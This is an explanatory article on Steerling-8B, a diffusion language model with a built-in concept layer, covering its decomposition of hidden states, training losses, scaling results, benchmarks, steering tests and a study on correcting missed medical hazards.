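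Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in blanks in text instead of always predicting the next token, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because it makes blanks a familiar input, unlike in an ordinary language model. They can therefore measure how much an input word matters by comparing it with a blank.

### Building the list of concepts

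To make the list, a language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The language model then named each remaining cluster, and near-duplicates were merged. Science accounts for 38% of the final concepts, technology for 15% and medicine for 8%. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

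A language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues had people check the concepts and their names. Nine people saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that they did not in 17%. In a second, blind round covering 34 concepts, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. These results suggest that the language model's names fit the words, but they don't show that Steerling-8B uses each concept as its name suggests.

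### Splitting the hidden state

For each labelled concept i, the layer computes an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the concept is present. It also stores a learned direction Kᵢ, a list of 4,096 numbers, the same length as the hidden state h. Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives the known part of the hidden state:

k = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

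The unknown part, u, is the same kind of sum over the unlabelled concepts. The residual, ε, is whatever remains:

ε = h − k − u

Splitting the hidden state also splits each token's logit, which the model calculates with that token's stored list W_y:

ℓ_y = (k + u + ε)·W_y = k₁(K₁·W_y) + k₂(K₂·W_y) + … + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The unknown term also splits into individual concepts. In the finished model, only the 32 most active labelled concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones contribute, so each logit has at most 160 concept terms plus the residual.

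For example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the current one is h = (3, 1). The token "goal" has the stored list (2, 1), so its logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. The example model has two labelled concepts and one unlabelled one.

| Part | Activation × direction | Result | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.8 × (2, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 3.2 |
| Music | 0.1 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
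| Unlabelled concept | 0.6 × (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.8 |
| Residual | – | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| Total | – | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

A concept's contribution to one token's logit is not enough to explain why the model chose that token. If "referee" had the stored list (2, 0), the football concept would add 3.2 to its logit as well. The concept would then raise both words' logits relative to the rest of the vocabulary, but it would not explain why the model chose "goal" over "referee".

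### The four training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, which have equal weight in Steerling-8B:

total loss = language loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The language loss is the usual cross-entropy over the hidden tokens. It uses the output of the concept layer, so the model learns to predict text through that layer.

The concept loss compares the activations of labelled concepts with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't say which token expresses the concept, so the program calculates the probability that the concept appears at least once:

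1 − (1 − k at token 1) × (1 − k at token 2) × …

If a concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.71. The loss is low when this probability is high for concepts on the passage's list and low for all others.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to supply what the labelled ones miss. It is the squared distance between u and a target, which is the hidden state minus the part that the correct labels would produce. If u matched the target and the labelled activations were also correct, the residual would be zero.

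The independence loss discourages the unlabelled concepts from repeating the labelled ones. It grows with the squared covariances between the numbers in k and those in u. Covariance measures only linear relationships, so it can miss others, such as the one between x₁ and |x₁| in the additive models described earlier. Madsen and colleagues argue that having no linear relationship is the right kind of independence here because the logits are a linear function of both parts.

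Two further measures stop the network from bypassing the labelled concepts. Training replaces the predicted labelled part with the one the correct labels would produce, always at first and half the time later. This makes it harder for the language loss to cause leakage. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter network, the concepts matched their names less well when the share of replacements was allowed to fall to zero, scoring about 2.6 on a five-point scale instead of 3.7. Training also drops the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model relies on it less.

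### What the exact breakdown proves

The contributions always add up to the logit because the residual is defined as the difference. Substituting its definition gives

k + u + ε = k + u + (h − k − u) = h

So in normal use, the layer passes on exactly the hidden state it received. Anyone could add such a layer to an ordinary language model, give the concepts random directions, and get an equally exact breakdown. If football's direction in the example were (−1, 3) instead of (2, 0), the contributions would still add up to 7, with 0.8 from football, 0.2 from music, 1.8 from the unlabelled concept and 4.2 from the residual.

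The breakdown does predict the effect of an edit at this last step. Setting football's activation to zero in the original example, with everything else fixed, lowers the logit for "goal" by exactly 3.2. The residual must keep its old value, because recalculating it would cancel the edit.

The prediction is exact even if a concept's name is incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also holds information about gender. Its contribution would be numerically correct, but someone who read only the name would misunderstand it. They also say they don't claim people can understand the whole model, most of which is an ordinary transformer.

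### How much the concepts contribute

Whether the concepts matter depends on the size of their contributions, which the training has to achieve. Madsen and colleagues measure this with

concept contribution = (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y|) / (|k·W_y| + |u·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the original toy example, this is (3.4 + 1.8) / 7 = 74%. With the arbitrary football direction, it falls to 40%. For Steerling-8B, the average was 85.1% after the main training run and 87.6% after a second, shorter run called mid-training.

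These figures include the unlabelled concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from the labelled ones. In the toy example, the labelled concepts supply only 49% of the logit. The measure can also overstate the concepts' role when their contributions cancel. If the labelled part added 10, the unlabelled part subtracted 10 and the residual added 2, concept contribution would be 91%, even though the final logit would equal the residual's contribution.

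Removing the residual would force every prediction through the concepts, but doing so reduced performance in the 1.5-billion-parameter trial. A model trained without a residual scored about 0.31 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, and one trained with it scored 0.36. Guessing among the four endings would score 0.25, so the model without a residual lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the residual.

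Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a different result for the full-size model, where removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the large model had a residual for most of its training and lost it only for the test, while the small one never had one. The residual may help a model learn even if the finished model has little need for it. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss damage that would show up in text the model writes.

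The model seems to recognise the labelled concepts. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting them in new text. The concept loss of 0.002 is much less informative than it looks, because nearly all concepts are absent from any one passage. In a test, the program that labelled the training text assigned about eight of the 33,732 concepts per passage. At that rate, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0022.

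### The scaling study

To find out whether the cost of the concept layer grows with model size, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. They chose four computing budgets for each family. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, giving the larger ones less text so that the total computing stayed about the same. They fitted a curve to the losses to find the best size, then fitted a power law to the best losses:

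lowest loss = a × C^α

C is the amount of computing, and α is negative because more computing lowers the loss. With α = −0.060, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 13%. A second formula includes an irreducible loss, which no increase in model size or data would remove. The table gives the estimates with 90% intervals.

| Family | Loss exponent α | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
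| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts these exponents by a small, fixed amount and that its performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. But when the exponents differ by a fixed amount, the gap in loss changes with scale. Taken literally, the exponents in the first two rows imply that each tenfold increase in computing improves the concept model by an extra 2.3% relative to the ordinary one. A large enough concept model would then be better than an ordinary model, which is hard to believe because the layer adds constraints.

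The smallest models probably explain this. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts small concept models at a large disadvantage that shrinks as they grow, which makes them seem to improve faster with size. Madsen and colleagues point out this bias themselves.

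The irreducible losses are also hard to interpret. They should depend mainly on how unpredictable the text is, and all four families used the same text. Yet the estimates for the concept models are about 0.7 lower, and one interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The formula apparently can't separate irreducible loss from the small models' handicap.

The listed computing budgets span a factor of about 17 for ordinary models and 31 for concept models, though Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1,000. The range exceeds 1,000 only if it includes Steerling-8B itself, which used about 250 times as much computing as the largest small-model budget.

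The small models predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, and the simpler power law predicted 2.25. The measured loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than the first formula predicted. This is useful evidence that developers can plan large concept models from small ones. It doesn't show how much the concept layer raises the loss, because measuring that would require an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained on the same data. The study gives no sign that this effect grows over the range tested, but it doesn't establish that the effect is constant.

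### Do larger models become easier to interpret?

Madsen and colleagues also report that all four of their interpretability measures improved with more computing. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the labelled and unlabelled parts separate, while more training text made each concept match its name better. A language model scored this match from 1 to 5 by comparing each concept's name with the tokens whose logits the concept raised most.

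The table compares Steerling-8B's measured values after mid-training with predictions based on the small models. One prediction formula uses total compute, and the other uses model size and the amount of text as separate inputs.

| Measure | Predicted from computing | Predicted from size and text | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept and name (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
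| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the independence loss was better than predicted, but this is true only of the first formula's prediction. The measured loss was more than twice what the second formula predicted, and the second formula fits the small models better. Under the first formula, concept contribution in diffusion models would approach 100%, while under the second it would level off at about 86%.

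These four measures cover only the concept layer and its output. They don't test whether people can follow the computation before that layer, and a larger network has more of that computation.

### Benchmarks

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Madsen and colleagues compared it with open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives results before instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

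| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

The other six models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11%, behind them. This is close to the paper's figure of roughly 10%. Steerling-8B trails some models by more, including LLaDA 8B, the only other diffusion model in the table. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 26% below the five models it was compared with on the six benchmarks mentioned earlier.

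Steerling-8B leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that benchmark, it would be 1 to 2 points behind both. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during mid-training, which included extra mathematical text, so the lead comes mostly from the choice of data.

Some of the gap to the stronger models comes from training mistakes unrelated to concepts, which is another reason the gaps in the table don't measure the concept layer's effect on performance. During the main training run, the program hid more and more of each text, until most tokens were missing. The MMLU score peaked about halfway through and then fell by around a quarter. Mid-training returned to hiding varied amounts and raised the score from 29.8% to 46.4%.

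### Steering the output

A developer can try to make Steerling-8B write about a concept by adding that concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers. The directions are part of the model, so the developer doesn't have to estimate them from its activity, as they would with an ordinary model. But the later layers still process the altered hidden state, so the developer can't predict the full effect from the exact breakdown at the output.

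Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before mid-training | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
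| Concept described in the prompt, before mid-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. Training had not included this kind of change, so mid-training included four short phases that added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the concept and using related words. Steering then worked better, but its overall score only matched that of describing the concept in the prompt, which needs no concept layer. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, while prompting produced better text.

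### A small-scale comparison with other designs

*The Standard Interpretable Model* compares a small version of Steerling with three other concept models and an ordinary language model. All five used the same four-layer transformer design and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and were trained on the same simple stories. The concept models had 623 concepts. One had no residual, and another had an unrestricted residual.

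The fourth concept model, called ICRM, is the paper's own proposal. Its concept part learns to predict tokens alone, and its residual part then learns to correct the errors:

loss for the residual part = error of (fixed concept prediction + residual)

"Fixed" means that this loss can't change the concept part, so training can't make the residual take over predictions from the concepts. That problem also affects models that add an equation to an unconstrained network. Switching off the residual leaves the same concept model that training without a residual would have produced.

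The model without a residual had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so the difference is more than 2.3 in loss per token. A few hundred concepts don't hold enough information to predict text well. The residual closed most of this gap in the other three models, and ICRM came closest to the ordinary model. ICRM's residual can reuse information that the concepts already hold, while the small Steerling's training discourages such reuse.

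The next test measured how much changing a concept altered the probabilities of the next token. The effect was about 33% as large with the unrestricted residual as with no residual, and about 67% as large with ICRM. The small Steerling showed the weakest effect. However, the test changed its concepts by adding directions to early layers, while it set the other models' concept activations directly, so the difference may be due as much to the method of intervention as to the model.

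Interventions did better on a second test, which measured the total probability of words related to a group of concepts when the group was suppressed or promoted. The small Steerling had the largest contrast between the two. Suppression brought the probability close to zero, and promotion raised it to about the level reached by the model without a residual. So interventions can control related words well even though their average effect on the whole set of probabilities is small.

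The paper also measures how many labelled concepts in the full Steerling-8B are needed to account for how small input changes affect the concept layer's output. About 500 were enough for more than 90% on the paper's scale. The analysis leaves out the unlabelled concepts, so it shows how concentrated the labelled part is but not how much of the complete prediction depends on it. Keeping only 16 active concepts made the dependence much easier to inspect but reduced the model's performance.

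### Correcting missed medical emergencies

If people can see which concepts a model uses, they might be able to correct its mistakes by changing those concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 short descriptions of patients, 144 of which doctors had judged to involve a hazard that needed attention. Steerling-8B recognised 51 of the 144 hazards, or 35%.

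For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed hazards of the same kind, leaving that case out of the calculation. They then replaced these concepts' activations with fixed values between 0 and 1, or with values typical of recognised hazards. The table covers the 132 hazards in cases written by a doctor. The model had missed 85 of them and recognised 47.

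| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to high but typical values | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

Every change introduced more missed hazards than it corrected, and the difference in effect between changing hazard concepts and changing random ones was not statistically significant. Setting hazard concepts to zero was also the best of the fixed settings, which is odd because strengthening them should have helped.

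Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the concepts. The model used random sampling for its original answers, and Basu and colleagues mention switching it off only for two methods they tested on another model. If the model answered each case again at random, with a one-in-three chance of recognising a hazard, it would correct about 33% of the misses and lose about 67% of the recognised hazards. The results for random concepts are close to these figures.

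The study is also a weak test of correction because Steerling-8B could hardly do the task. It flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so its answers were little help in identifying which patients were in danger. The version released in February had not been instruction-tuned, and only about 8% of its concepts concern medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe the whole set as medical. They also replaced activations directly, whereas mid-training had prepared the model for directions added to its hidden state.

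The researchers had somewhat more success with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model that recognised 65 of the 144 hazards. A simple classifier trained on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, so those states contained the information even when the model's answer was wrong. Adding a direction calculated from recognised and missed hazards corrected 19 of the 79 misses and made the model miss only 4 of the 65 hazards it had recognised. Changing features found by a sparse autoencoder had no effect on any answer. The best method in the study therefore needed no built-in concepts, but it still left about three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected.
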